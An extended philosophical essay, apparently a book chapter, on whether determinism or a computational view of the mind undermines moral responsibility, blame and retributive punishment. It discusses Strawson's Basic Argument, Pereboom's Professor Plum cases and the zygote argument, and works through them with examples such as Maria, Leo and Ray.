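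Dennett adds that responsible agents must be punishable. He thinks of responsible people as members of a "Moral Agents Club", which society created but which is still real, as money is. Besides being punishable, members are well informed, have reasonably well-ordered desires, respond to reasons, are not controlled by anyone else and could have done otherwise in his broad sense. A robot with backed-up memory and endlessly replaceable parts would have little to fear from punishment, so Dennett would not admit it unless its makers made it as vulnerable as people are.

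Maria would qualify as a moral agent. She knows what it is like to lose money, can see that the owner will mind, and would be ashamed if her friends found out what she had done.

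## Who is responsible if genes and upbringing made the decision-maker?

Maria can weigh reasons, and what happens to the wallet depends on her decision. But she did not choose the temperament she was born with, the family that raised her or most of the experiences that made her someone who would keep it. Many people who accept that she has agency think this rules out basic desert, because nobody deserves blame for acting on a character they did not create. She seems to lack what philosophers call *sourcehood*, which means being the origin of one's act in whatever sense responsibility requires.

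### The Basic Argument

The British philosopher Galen Strawson thinks nobody could have sourcehood. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, sets out what he calls the Basic Argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. When people act for reasons, what they do depends on how they are mentally, including their values and preferences.
2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for how they are mentally, at least in some respects.
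3. To be truly responsible for that, they must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in becoming so.
4. Nobody can make such a choice without already having some principles to choose by. Call these P<sub>1</sub>.
5. To be truly responsible for the result, they must be responsible for having P<sub>1</sub>. So they must have chosen P<sub>1</sub> by earlier principles, P<sub>2</sub>, and so on.
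6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

Here is how the regress might look in Maria's life:

| Age | What Maria did | Why she did it |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Kept the wallet | She puts her own security before the interests of strangers |
| 23 | Resolved to put her own security first | A flatmate had cheated her, and she hated feeling foolish |
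| 11 | Taught herself never to look foolish | Classmates had laughed at her, and she minded more than most children would |
| 3 | Cried whenever anyone laughed at her | She was born with a sensitive temperament, into a family that teased |

Maria did something at every age, and some of what she did changed her. But the explanation ends with things she did not do.

A program that rewrites its own rules runs into the same regress, because it needs an earlier rule to decide what to rewrite, and it cannot have written the first one. The argument does not depend on people being computations or on determinism. Adding a random step to any row of the table would only add luck. Strawson also considers a self that is separate from a person's character and takes that character's inclinations into account when deciding. That self would still decide as it did because of how it was, so even an immaterial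 soul would have this problem.

Compatibilists reject step 2. They say Maria is responsible if she acts without compulsion, threats and the like, however she came to be the way she is. Strawson accepts that people can be responsible in that sense, but he means a stronger kind of responsibility, one that would make sense of the idea that God could justly send some people to hell and others to heaven. Without it, he says, punishing people for their actions is ultimately no more just than punishing them for the colour of their hair.

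The comparison with hair is incomplete, because an argument could have persuaded Maria to hand the wallet in but can't change anyone's hair colour. Strawson can reply that this explains why blame is useful, not why she deserves it. But his story of heaven and hell makes step 2 look more secure than it is. Torturing someone for ever because of a character they did not create seems monstrous, but it is much less obvious that Maria must have created her character to deserve a reproach.

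Strawson thinks ordinary people have the strong kind of responsibility in mind, and reports that only two of the students he discussed the argument with over fifteen years rejected it. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, replies that common sense both supports and contradicts the demand for self-creation. That seems right, because we blame a cruel man without asking whether he made himself cruel, but blame him less when we learn that he had a bad childhood.

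Strawson admits, in the interview *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, that he can't live with his conclusion from day to day. He explains that if you are about to spend your last ten-pound note on a cake and someone outside the shop is collecting for Oxfam, what you do next seems completely up to you, even if you have just read the Basic Argument and found nothing wrong with it.

### Biology all the way down

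The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky fills in the history that Strawson leaves abstract. *You did it of your own free will?* (Sapolsky, 2024), an extract from his book *Determined* (2023), traces a piece of behaviour back through its causes. Neurons caused it a second earlier, triggered by sights, memories and emotions. Hormones over the previous hours and days affected how sensitive the brain was to those triggers. Before that came months of experience that changed the neurons, then adolescence, childhood, the womb and genes. Ecological conditions centuries ago also shaped the culture in which the person's mother raised them. Sapolsky concludes that we are nothing more or less than biological and environmental luck.

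He asks readers to imagine a graduation ceremony where everyone congratulates a graduate and hardly looks at the man emptying the bins. If the man had had her genes, her time in the womb and her childhood of piano lessons, and she had had his, they would have changed places.

Philosophy Now's *Determined by Robert Sapolsky* accepts Sapolsky's argument and adds that the "grit" people use to overcome hardship also comes from genes and surroundings. Philosophers have been less convinced. Fischer, in a review of *Determined*, objects that Sapolsky defines free will as requiring determinism to be false but never argues against compatibilism. The philosopher Kieran Setiya (2025), in *Reader's Digest*, finds the same gap and criticises the historian Jessica Riskin for overlooking it in her unfavourable review. Riskin had instead attacked Sapolsky's claim that all the sciences together leave no room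 for free will, even though, as he concedes, no single one proves determinism.

Sapolsky also points out that we stopped blaming people for epileptic seizures once we understood their causes, and expects the same to happen with all behaviour. Fischer calls this a hasty generalisation. We excuse people with certain conditions because those conditions interfere with practical reasoning, and ordinary causes of behaviour often don't. Dennett made a similar point with his examples of lesions.

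These objections show that Sapolsky has not proved his conclusion, but not that it is false. Strawson's step 2 would supply the premise Sapolsky needs to get from our actions having causes to our not deserving blame for them. The graduation story is also a good reason to be humble about success, since the graduate can't take credit for being someone who kept studying. But her efforts still made a difference, because she would not have graduated if she had stopped.

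### Professor Plum

The American philosopher Derk Pereboom tries to show that determined people lack basic desert without asking anyone to accept step 2 at the start. Gregg Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* sets out his argument, which uses four cases. In all of them, Professor Plum reasons selfishly and decides to kill someone called White. Only the origin of his reasoning changes:

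| Case | What makes Plum reason so selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts thinking about White |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life |
| 3 | His community trained him this way before he was able to resist |
| 4 | He had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe |

Plum satisfies the usual compatibilist conditions every time. He approves of the desire he acts on, as Frankfurt's theory requires. His deliberation is responsive to reasons, as Fischer's theory requires, and his desire is not irresistible.

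In an earlier version of Case 1, the neuroscientists controlled Plum from moment to moment. Critics objected that Plum would then hardly be an agent. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom accepts that constant control invites this objection, so he now uses a single button press instead. He compares its effect to that of a bad smell or disappointing news, which can make people behave worse without ending their agency.

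Pereboom puts numbers on his example. In these exact circumstances, Plum will decide to kill White if his reasoning has at least 15 units of egoism. The neuroscientists give him exactly 15, the most their equipment can produce. If Plum had just heard about a generous pay rise, the threshold would have been 16, and he would have let White live. A pay rise is not a moral reason to spare someone, but Pereboom also stipulates that Plum sometimes acts on moral reasons.

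Pereboom thinks Plum clearly doesn't deserve blame in Case 1. He then argues that no step from one case to the next could make Plum blameworthy. If Plum is excused when neuroscientists press a button seconds before he decides, he should also be excused when they program him decades earlier. It shouldn't matter whether neuroscientists or a community shaped him, or whether anyone intended the result. In Pereboom's view, the best explanation of why Plum isn't blameworthy in any of the four cases is that factors beyond his control determined his decision. If so, nobody in a deterministic universe deserves blame in the basic sense.

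### A zygote made for one act

Alfred Mele's case moves all the interference to before the agent's birth. Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011), quotes it in full. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and its laws, and she works out that if she assembles a particular zygote in a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man who brings the event about. The man, Ernie, turns out to be sane, self-controlled and good at deliberating. Thirty years later he thinks the matter over, judges that a certain act is best and does it. The argument runs:

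1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not free or morally responsible for anything.
2. There is no significant difference, as far as freedom and responsibility go, between how his zygote came about and how any normal zygote comes about in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Schlosser writes in *Manipulation and the zygote argument* that many philosophers consider this the strongest argument of its kind. In Case 1, the neuroscientists interfere with a character Plum already has, but Diana does nothing to Ernie once he exists. Mele does not endorse the conclusion, because he is undecided about the first premise.

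### The image of a written program

Pereboom says that the neuroscientists in Case 2 "programmed" Plum, and comparing people to programs makes such cases more persuasive. We usually think of a program as having an author, who gets the credit or the blame when it does what the author wanted. A program can also seem to contain its results before it runs, so that running it only reveals a decision someone else has already made.

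Setiya reports Riskin's point that the idea of living things as machines comes partly from theologians who argued that organisms are complicated machines and so must have had a designer. Someone who calls Maria a program may likewise imagine that she has an author, without any reason to think so.

But computations don't need authors, as the self-copying programs in the Nautilus experiment showed. Maria's genes didn't contain a decision about the wallet either, since what she did also depended on thirty-four years of input. In *Undetermined*, Mitchell (2025) thinks Sapolsky makes a related mistake by treating the brain as a preconfigured algorithm with one answer ready for each situation. In Mitchell's view, our brains tune the algorithm as we go, so we can work out what to do in situations nothing prepared us for.

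This makes Maria's deciding look much less like reading out an answer. But it doesn't stop Strawson's regress, because a brain that tunes itself still started with some way of tuning. Computational sourcehood doesn't stop the regress either. If Ernie has that property, Diana could not have worked out what he would do without going through something like a copy of his deliberation. His thinking would then be an essential part of her plan, but she would still have chosen his zygote because of what that thinking would lead him to do.

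### Maria had no Diana

Compatibilists can reply that nobody else's will controlled Maria. Under Dennett's distinction between causing and controlling, the distant past helped cause her decision but did not control it. The neuroscientists and Diana, by contrast, had goals and arranged for someone to carry them out.

*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes how the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin turns this into a dilemma. Perhaps we excuse Plum because we see him as someone else's tool. If that is a good reason, he differs from ordinary people, who are nobody's tools. If it is a bad reason, our reaction to him is not evidence that he lacks responsibility.

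However, we can remove the manipulator and see whether the reaction changes. De Marco and Cyr discuss Natalie, a very kind woman. While she sleeps, an electromagnetic storm replaces her values with those of a killer, and the next day she calmly decides to murder her neighbour and does it. Many people who excuse Plum will also excuse Natalie, although nobody intended to change her. Pereboom makes the same point with a machine that formed by accident and does to Plum what the neuroscientists did.

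Suppose a thief writes a program that keeps any lost wallet containing more than £100 if nobody is watching. Elsewhere, random changes and selection produce exactly the same program. The two will make the same choice in every situation, so neither has more control over what it does. In the first case we can also blame the thief, and perhaps feel sorry for the program as the thief's victim, but that doesn't explain why a designed agent would have less control.

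### Blaming Ernie after all

If the designer makes so little difference, one can also conclude that the designed agent is responsible. Fischer defends this view of Ernie with a case in which John and Mary's contraception fails, and thirty years later their son Ernie does something wrong after thinking it over. Nobody would excuse him on the grounds that his parents had not planned to have him. Nor would it matter if they had planned to have him, or if they had somehow known what he would do and conceived him for that reason. Fischer then replaces the parents with Diana, the designer, and still holds Ernie responsible.

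This argument is convincing about Ernie, because it is hard to see how other people's intentions thirty years earlier could affect what he deserves now. But it doesn't prove that people whose actions are determined deserve blame. As Fischer admits, anyone who starts with Diana can reason in the opposite direction and excuse the son of John and Mary. He calls the result a "Dialectical Stalemate".

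Michael McKenna does the same with Plum. He starts with Case 4, where he thinks we have no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible, and works back to Case 1 using Pereboom's own claim that nothing relevant changes between the cases. Pereboom answers that someone with an open mind about Case 4 should let the other cases influence them. That is fair, but Case 4 can also influence how they judge the other cases. Pereboom says that his argument is "not rationally coercive", and that a compatibilist who doesn't share his reaction to Plum is not being irrational.

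A weaker version of the argument is harder to reject. The philosopher Patrick Todd suggests that critics of compatibilism only need us to accept that Ernie's history makes him somewhat less to blame, even if not blameless, and that the same reduction applies to everyone in a deterministic universe. Some compatibilists answer that they can accept this, since people could be less to blame than we thought and still deserve some blame.

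### The wrong kind of history

Many compatibilists think Plum's history in Case 1 is what excuses him. Two of Mele's other characters show why. Chuck enjoys killing. When he was younger, he had doubts about his cruelty and freely set out to get rid of them. Sally was one of the kindest people on earth until last night, when a team of psychologists erased her values and gave her Chuck's. Today each of them kills someone. They have much the same values and the same ability to reason, yet most of us would blame Chuck and not Sally. The obvious explanation is how they acquired their values. The psychologists bypassed Sally's capacity to assess her own values and decide which to keep.

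Andrei Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that when someone intervenes directly in a person's deliberation, as in cases like Plum's, what the person then does is not an exercise of their agency at all. If so, we can learn nothing about ordinary people from Case 1.

History is a good explanation of why we excuse Sally and Natalie. It can't excuse Ernie, though, because he had no earlier values for Diana to bypass, and he has developed and examined his values as anyone else would. A compatibilist who relies on history therefore has to accept that Ernie is responsible. Fischer accepts this, while also excusing Plum in Case 1. Some new parents and religious converts are also awkward cases for the historical view, because their values change suddenly, in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, and we still hold them responsible for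 what they do afterwards.

All of these cases may trouble us for reasons other than determinism. De Marco and Cyr describe a woman whom manipulators have changed in the same way as Sally, but who lives in an indeterministic world. Until the last moment, she might kill either of two neighbours or faint. She kills one, and she seems no more to blame than Sally. Mickelson suggests the problem is that Ernie played no part in creating himself, which would be true whether or not the laws were deterministic. If so, the zygote argument leads back to the Basic Argument, and libertarians have as much reason to worry about it as compatibilists do.

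### Willing what you will

People can change themselves, though nobody can create themselves from nothing. Those who dispute what this change achieves often appeal to Schopenhauer's saying that we can do what we will but cannot will what we will. This is the popular version of a passage in his 1839 prize essay on the freedom of the will, where he wrote that at any given moment of your life you can will only one definite thing.

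In the Antikythera chapter, Agüera y Arcas accepts that nobody can choose to wake up tomorrow as a different person. Your values, such as putting honesty above loyalty, are part of what makes you yourself. But he thinks the first half of the saying "trumps the second", because people can change what they want, for example by learning to like blue cheese.

He is right about what people can do over time. Schopenhauer's original remark is about a single moment, so both can be true. Maria might decide to return every small thing she finds for a year. She might come to enjoy how pleased the owners are, and by 36 she could hand in a wallet without having to think about it. She would have changed her own will, using her own judgment about what sort of person to be.

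Strawson agrees that people can change themselves, but he asks why one person tries and another doesn't, and why one succeeds. Suppose Maria has a cousin just like her who never makes the experiment because she never heard the idea. The difference between them at 36 is partly Maria's doing, but she was lucky to hear the idea and to have the temperament to act on it. The libertarian Robert Kane holds that people make themselves through moral struggles whose outcomes are undetermined. Strawson replies that someone whose struggle goes well still seems merely lucky.

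We usually treat responsibility for one's character as a matter of degree, though if it has to be complete, self-revision provides none of it. A middle-aged man who has had decades, good advice and plenty of chances to control his temper has done more to shape his character than a boy of six, and we blame him more for that reason. That difference would remain even if Strawson were right that neither of them is the ultimate source of anything.

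### Where this leaves desert

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* explains that sceptics who reject basic desert also reject the practices that depend on it, such as resentment and retributive punishment. The cases of Plum and Ernie make basic desert harder to defend. It is uncomfortable to say that Ernie deserves to suffer just for having knowingly done wrong when someone with complete knowledge could have predicted that wrong from his first cell. Many compatibilists accept this discomfort, which they can do without contradiction, and neither side has found a case that the other has to accept.

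The same cases don't threaten effective agency. Apart from those who share Buckareff's doubts about Case 1, both sides agree that Plum and Ernie deliberate and act on what they decide. Pereboom's argument against compatibilists would fail if Plum's reasoning made no difference to whether White lived.

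## Does blame make sense towards a being that works like a machine?

Suppose Leo promises to drive his friend Anna to a hospital appointment. On the day, he decides to watch a football match instead and ignores her calls. She misses the appointment and has to wait three months for another. If Leo's decision was a computation, does it make any more sense for Anna to be angry with him than with a car that won't start?

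The biologist Richard Dawkins thinks it isn't. When the website Edge asked its contributors for a dangerous idea, Dawkins (2006), in *Let's all stop beating Basil's car*, answered with a scene from a British television comedy. The hotel owner Basil Fawlty warns his broken-down car, counts to three, gives it one more chance and then thrashes it with a branch. We laugh because he should be checking the spark plugs. Dawkins wonders why we don't laugh just as much at a judge who punishes a criminal. His argument is roughly this:

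1. When a machine goes wrong, it makes no sense to blame it. We should find the fault and repair it.
2. The laws of physics govern human brains as surely as they govern machines.
3. So when people do wrong, it makes no sense to blame them either. We should look for the fault in their genes, upbringing or education.

Dawkins thinks evolution built blame into our brains as part of a "useful fiction" that people are intentional agents, which saves us from working out what is really going on. He hopes we will grow out of it but doubts he ever will.

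The conclusion doesn't follow, because thrashing the car is silly only because a car cannot understand a warning, not because it obeys the laws of physics. If Basil had given the same warning to a slow waiter, the waiter might have hurried up. Leo's brain obeys the same laws as the car, but if Anna tells him what he did to her, understanding her complaint can change what he does next time. What he did also need not be the result of a malfunction, since his neurons may all be working normally and he may just have cared more about the football.

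But this shows only that blame can work on people. Dawkins could agree and still say that nobody deserves it.

### Resentment and its excuses

In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson (1963) began with our everyday dealings with other people. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings *reactive attitudes*. They are reactions to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show us, and they rest on a demand that others treat us with some regard.

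Anna resents Leo partly because of the appointment, but mostly because he cared so little about her. A friend who hears the story may be indignant on her behalf, and Leo may feel guilty. Strawson thought these three kinds of reaction belong together. A person who resented every injury to himself but never minded injuries to others would be a "moral solipsist".

Strawson contrasted all this with the *objective attitude*, which is seeing someone as a thing to manage, treat, train or avoid. It can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. You can't quarrel or reason with someone you see only in this way, though you can fight with them or talk to them. Dawkins recommends something close to this attitude when he says we should regard murderers and vandals as "faulty units". We can all adopt the objective attitude towards ordinary people for a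 while, out of curiosity or to rest from the strain of a relationship. Anna does so if she stops being angry and starts wondering what kind of childhood produces a man like Leo.

Some excuses show that what a person did was not a sign of ill will or indifference. Others show that the person is not someone of whom we can make the usual demands, at least for now:

| What Anna finds out | What it shows about Leo | What happens to her resentment |
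|---|---|---|
| A neighbour collapsed, and he stayed until the ambulance came | He had a better reason to stay than to go | It goes, and he is the same friend as before |
| The hospital changed the date, and her message never reached him | He didn't know | It goes, and he is the same friend as before |
| He was having a psychotic episode | He had lost touch with reality | It gives way to worry about getting him treatment |
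| He wanted to watch the match | He cared too little about her | It stays |

Strawson used this distinction to argue that determinism excuses nobody:

1. Excuses such as "he didn't know" work by showing that the person meant no harm. Determinism does not imply that nobody ever means harm.
2. Excuses such as "he is out of his mind" or "he's only a child" work by showing that the person is abnormal or immature. No consistent theory could imply that everyone is abnormal.
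3. So determinism gives people neither kind of excuse.
4. The only remaining possibility is that believing in determinism should make us take the objective attitude to everyone, normal or not. Strawson thought people could not keep this up. If we could choose, the sensible way to decide would be to ask what human life would gain or lose, and whether determinism is true would be irrelevant.

The argument applies equally to computation. If Leo tells Anna, "My brain computed that I should stay at home," she still cannot tell whether he knew about the appointment or cared about it. If he had driven her there, his brain would have computed that decision too.

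Strawson also pointed out that we gradually come to treat children as responsible. He thought it would be grotesque to suppose that their behaviour gradually stops being determined. An adult is also as much a computation as a toddler. As children grow up, they understand more about what other people can expect. Similarly, when psychoanalysts talk about restoring a patient's freedom, they mean that the patient will act more from conscious purposes, not that fewer causes will be at work.

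### Could everyone have the excuse?

The second step is the weakest. Russell, in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, objects that Strawson confuses being abnormal with being incapable. Not everyone can have unusually bad eyesight, but everyone could be blind. A sceptic can therefore say that we excuse Leo during a psychotic episode because he can't help what he does, and that if people are computations, none of them can help what they do.

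Whether this reply works depends on which incapacity excuses people. Strawson said little about that, but Russell describes an answer from the philosopher R. Jay Wallace. For Wallace, a responsible person must be able to grasp and apply moral reasons, and to control their behaviour in light of them. Leo may lack both abilities during a psychotic episode, but he has both while watching football. The computational account gives no reason to think otherwise, since a computation can respond to reasons.

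A sceptic could say instead that we excuse Leo when he is ill because he didn't make himself ill, and add that he didn't make himself selfish either. Strawson himself accepted that we tend towards the objective attitude when someone was "peculiarly unfortunate in his formative circumstances". If a terrible childhood softens our resentment, perhaps ordinary bad luck should too. A compatibilist can answer that such a childhood excuses people only as far as it has damaged the abilities Wallace describes, although we often feel some sympathy even when those abilities seem intact. Strawson's argument therefore shows that "nobody is to blame" doesn't follow directly from "it was computed", but it leaves his son's Basic Argument unanswered.

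Russell also criticises Strawson's claim that we could never give up the reactive attitudes. We may be unable to stop being *prone* to resentment, but it doesn't follow that any particular case of resentment is justified. People will always be prone to fear, yet a nervous passenger can learn that none of their fears about flying is reasonable, even if they still feel afraid. In the same way, Anna's resentment might be natural, even unavoidable, without being justified.

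### What Anna can feel and say

It helps to be clear about what blame is. Brink and Nelkin (2024) point out that we can judge someone blameworthy without blaming them, and can blame someone without feeling much. Anna might be too fond of Leo to hold the appointment against him, for instance, even though she knows he was in the wrong. It is therefore hard to define blame as a judgement or as a feeling. Another approach is to ask what blame does, and one thing it often does is communicate. People who disagree about desert can still agree about a good deal of what Anna should say to Leo:

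| How one thinks of blame | What Anna may feel | What she may say to Leo |
|---|---|---|
| As a mistake, like thrashing a car | Frustration and curiosity | "Let's work out what went wrong with you." |
| As deserved resentment | Resentment, and some satisfaction if he feels guilty | "You ought to feel terrible about this." |
| As moral protest | Resentment at being treated this way | "You can't treat me like that." |
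| As a way to put things right in future, without desert | Hurt, disappointment and a resolve not to put up with it again | "That was wrong. Why did you do it, and what will you do next time?" |

People who think Leo deserves resentment in the basic sense believe he ought to feel guilty whether or not it does any good. Strawson thought that resentment and indignation involve withdrawing some of our goodwill from a wrongdoer and being more willing to let them suffer, while still treating them as a member of the moral community. In his view, these attitudes give words like "desert" their meaning, and the words need no metaphysical basis. This plausibly explains what Anna means when she says Leo deserves to feel bad, but a sceptic can understand her and still doubt that his feeling bad is good in itself.

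If blame is mainly a protest, what matters is what Anna is asking of Leo, not what he ought to suffer. *Scaffolding Agency* (McGeer, 2018) describes a popular view on which to resent someone is to address a moral demand to them. It makes no sense to address a demand to a car, which can't understand or meet it. Leo can do both, whether or not he created his own character.

Derk Pereboom denies basic desert and bases his account of blame on protest. His book *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions* recommends giving up the retributive feelings that go with basic desert. Its chapter *The Stance of Moral Protest* gives forward-looking reasons for protesting: it can protect people, repair relationships, restore victims' integrity and help wrongdoers improve. Pereboom distinguishes guilt, which includes the thought that one deserves to feel pain, from regret, which hurts but need not include that thought.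 Leo could hate what he did to Anna without thinking that his misery makes the world better.

In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom keep a kind of responsibility they call *answerability*. People are answerable for an act if it reflects their judgement about what to do, so that others can ask them to justify it. Anna can ask Leo, "Why did you decide to do that?" His answer may show what he thinks is important, and she can then demand an apology or ask him to change. *Accountability*, as philosophers usually define it, also permits resentment and retribution, and Caruso and Pereboom reject it when it rests on basic desert. They have no objection to people taking charge of a task or paying compensation, so Leo could still help Anna get an earlier appointment and pay for her taxi.

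This seems far from ordinary anger. In *Morality is motivated by getting revenge*, Caruso argues that we share with other animals an urge to strike back when someone betrays our trust, and that we believe in basic desert because we need to justify that urge. However, *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, a commentary on Pereboom, finds that much of what we already do when we blame people is ask for an explanation, call the act wrong and request change. After interviewing Caruso about his book *How to Live Well Without Free Will*, Carroll (2026) likewise says in *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will* that they differ little on substance, although they disagree about some of the terms.

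Forward-looking blame is a good answer to Strawson's worry that without resentment we could only manage one another. Anna asks Leo for his reasons and listens to his reply, which she could not do if she saw him purely as an object. Forward-looking blame also does not allow her to blame people whenever that would be useful. Falsely accusing Leo might make him more punctual, but she can't honestly protest a wrong he didn't commit.

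The case is harder if Leo already recognises what he did, feels awful about it and has resolved never to do it again. Anna has no need to reform him, yet she still seems entitled to complain. Pereboom can say that she has her own standing to defend and a friendship to repair. But suppose Leo has also apologised, and Anna accepts that he will change but still thinks he should feel worse than he does. Someone who believes in basic desert can say that she may be right, whereas Pereboom and Caruso would want her to let it go. Many people would give a friend the same advice, whatever they thought about free will.

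### Blame as a way of building capacities

Other philosophers keep desert but give it a forward-looking justification. Caruso and Pereboom attribute this approach to Daniel Dennett and Manuel Vargas. Under the rules of football, a player who commits a foul deserves to have a free kick awarded against them. The referee doesn't calculate whether this free kick will do any good, but the rule exists because it makes for a better game. Similarly, Anna can say that Leo deserves blame because he knowingly let her down. On this view, the practice that allows her to say this is justified because it deters wrongdoing and helps people become morally better. *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (Dennett, 2017) presents this as the sort of free will worth defending, one that fits with neuroscience and justifies both praise and blame.

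Desert in this approach depends on the good that the practice does, so it is not basic. A sceptic may object that Leo is harmed by a practice that mostly benefits others. The objection has some force when the harm is serious, but an angry phone call from a friend does little harm, and Leo benefits too if he becomes someone people can trust.

Victoria McGeer explains how blame could make people better. She thinks being responsible is like having a skill. In her view, the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them comes in degrees, needs practice and fades without feedback, much of which comes from other people's reactions. She calls blame *proleptic* because it helps to bring about the ability it presupposes. Some followers of Strawson instead think being responsible is like being fashionable, in that a community's norms determine who counts. Others compare it to being red, a feature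 that our reactions help us notice but that would be there anyway.

If Anna's complaint goes well, it works like this:

1. Anna tells Leo that he let her down. She treats him as someone who can see why that matters.
2. Leo recognises a reason that he ignored on the day. He feels guilty and says that he will do better.
3. Anna sees that he has understood, and forgives him.
4. Her forgiveness makes Leo more confident that he can be a reliable friend, and he becomes a little better at noticing when people depend on him.

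Leo could instead answer indignantly that Anna has cancelled on him five times without a word. They would then have to argue about what friends owe each other, and one or both of them might learn something.

McGeer uses this account to reinterpret the phrase "you could have done otherwise". In her view, Anna is telling Leo that he can do better, and by saying so she helps make it true. Compatibilists often take the phrase to mean that Leo would have responded to the reasons in many similar situations, but McGeer thinks this makes his failure look like an unlucky glitch, for which we should console him. Her reading fits a computational organism well because it requires only that Anna's words can change how Leo makes decisions later, not that the same brain in the same state could have produced a different decision.

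McGeer also reinterprets desert, which is the philosophical drawback of her account. She asks whether people deserve the feedback they need to develop as moral agents, and it is easy to agree that they do. But Pereboom could accept nearly everything she says about improving people and still deny that Leo deserves to suffer for what he has done.

*A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* raises a different problem, which is that someone may meet McGeer's requirement for responsibility and still do the right thing for the wrong reason. McGeer requires only that people can be influenced by others' reactions when they experience those reactions as moral address. Leo might turn up next time because he dreads another scene, without seeing that Anna was relying on him. The paper accepts that McGeer has a sophisticated reply, but argues that this reply changes what it means to be sensitive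 to moral reasons.

The objection shows that blame can produce obedience when we want understanding, but it doesn't show that obedience never leads to understanding. Strawson remarked that with children, rehearsals gradually turn into true performances, and the same can happen with adults. Leo may drive Anna to her next appointment only to avoid a row, but on the way she might tell him how frightened she has been about the results.

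## How should wrongdoers be punished if their acts were computed?

Anna's anger costs Leo an uncomfortable phone call, but a court can take away years of a person's life. Suppose Ray breaks into a house while its owners are away and steals their jewellery, and a judge sends him to prison for two years. If Ray's decision was a computation, whether the sentence is just depends on what it is for. There are four main aims:

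| Aim | What the sentence should achieve | What must be true | Does it need basic desert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Ray suffers as he deserves to | He is guilty and deserves to suffer for it | Yes |
| Deterrence | Ray and others are afraid to burgle | Threats affect what people do | No |
| Incapacitation | Ray can't get into anyone's house | He is likely to burgle again | No |
| Reform | Ray no longer wants to burgle | He can change | No |

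The last three aims concern the future and are compatible with the computational account. The threat of prison is an input that changes what many people decide, and locked doors confine any kind of organism. Retribution concerns what Ray has already done. List uses the philosopher Alec Walen's definition, under which retributivists claim that serious wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did, that it is good in itself if a legitimate authority makes them suffer, and that nobody may deliberately punish the innocent or punish the guilty too much. People who reject basic desert must give up the first two claims but can keep the third for other reasons.

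Many people hold on to retribution because the other aims of punishment seem to permit terrible things. Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, discuss two standard examples: executing people for parking offences might almost eliminate those offences, and convicting an innocent person might deter real criminals. They answer that neither policy would make a real society happier, because everyone would live in fear of clerical errors, and deliberately convicting innocent people would corrupt the courts. Critics agree that such policies are wrong but reject this explanation, because killing someone for double parking would be wrong even if it worked.

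### Mr Puppet

Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen accept that neuroscience does not undermine the law's rules, but they predict that it will erode public support for retribution. In their view, courts officially consider only whether a defendant was rational, while most people want to know whether the act was really his doing or that of his genes, upbringing or brain.

Greene and Cohen's main example is Mr Puppet, who commits a murder when a drug deal goes wrong. At his trial, a scientist testifies to having designed him. The scientist chose Mr Puppet's genes, picked a mother who would let him cry for hours, and told his teachers, friends and enemies how to treat him. The method works on 95 per cent of the people the scientist designs. Mr Puppet is as rational as any other murderer, so he is legally guilty. Greene and Cohen think we would want to keep him off the streets but would pity him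 more than condemn him. They add that other offenders differ from him only in that nobody planned their genes and surroundings.

Mr Puppet closely resembles Pereboom's Professor Plum, and compatibilists can reply to both in the same way. Greene and Cohen add a prediction that neuroscience will persuade people whom philosophy has not. They imagine a film of your brain choosing between soup and salad, with the neurons for soup in red and those for salad in blue. You could slow it down to find the moment when the blue neurons start to fire more than the red ones. They expect that jurors who grew up with such films would no longer wonder whether a jealous husband killed his wife of his own free will.

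Jurors could just as well draw the opposite conclusion. Greene and Cohen insist that there is no self behind the brain directing it. If so, a film of the husband's brain choosing murder shows him choosing murder. Someone who excuses him because "his brain did it" still imagines him as separate from his brain, which is the mistake Greene and Cohen want to correct. They can answer that he is excused because forces beyond his control made his brain that way, but that is the old argument about sourcehood, and the film adds little to it.

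They argue more convincingly that people may never stop resenting one another in daily life, but could set resentment aside when they write criminal laws or decide whether someone should be put to death. They compare this to the curvature of space, which we can ignore when we walk round a supermarket but not when we launch a spacecraft.

### A cause is not an excuse

Stephen Morse, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks neuroscience gives no reason to change the legal view of responsibility. Morse (2007) points out that no doctrine of civil or criminal law uses free will as a criterion. Courts ask what defendants intended and knew, whether they could reason, and whether they acted under compulsion. Under the English M'Naghten rule, for example, an insanity defence requires "a defect of reason, from disease of the mind".

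Morse calls it "the fundamental psycholegal error" to think that a cause is in itself an excuse. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Everything people do has causes, including events in their brains.
2. If having a cause were an excuse, everyone would have one.
3. The law excuses only some people, such as young children and people with severe delusions.
4. So what excuses them is something other than having a cause, usually a lack of rationality.

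If a scan showed that Ray's brain responds unusually strongly to rewards, Morse would ask whether Ray understood that he was stealing and could weigh the reasons against it. If he could, the scan may help explain the burglary, but it doesn't excuse it. If Ray has dementia and thought the house was his own, he has an excuse, and a court could establish this without a scan. Morse is also wary of defences based on irresistible impulses. In an earlier article, he argues that forensic clinicians understand such impulses less well than they assume, and that most of these cases are better treated as failures of rationality.

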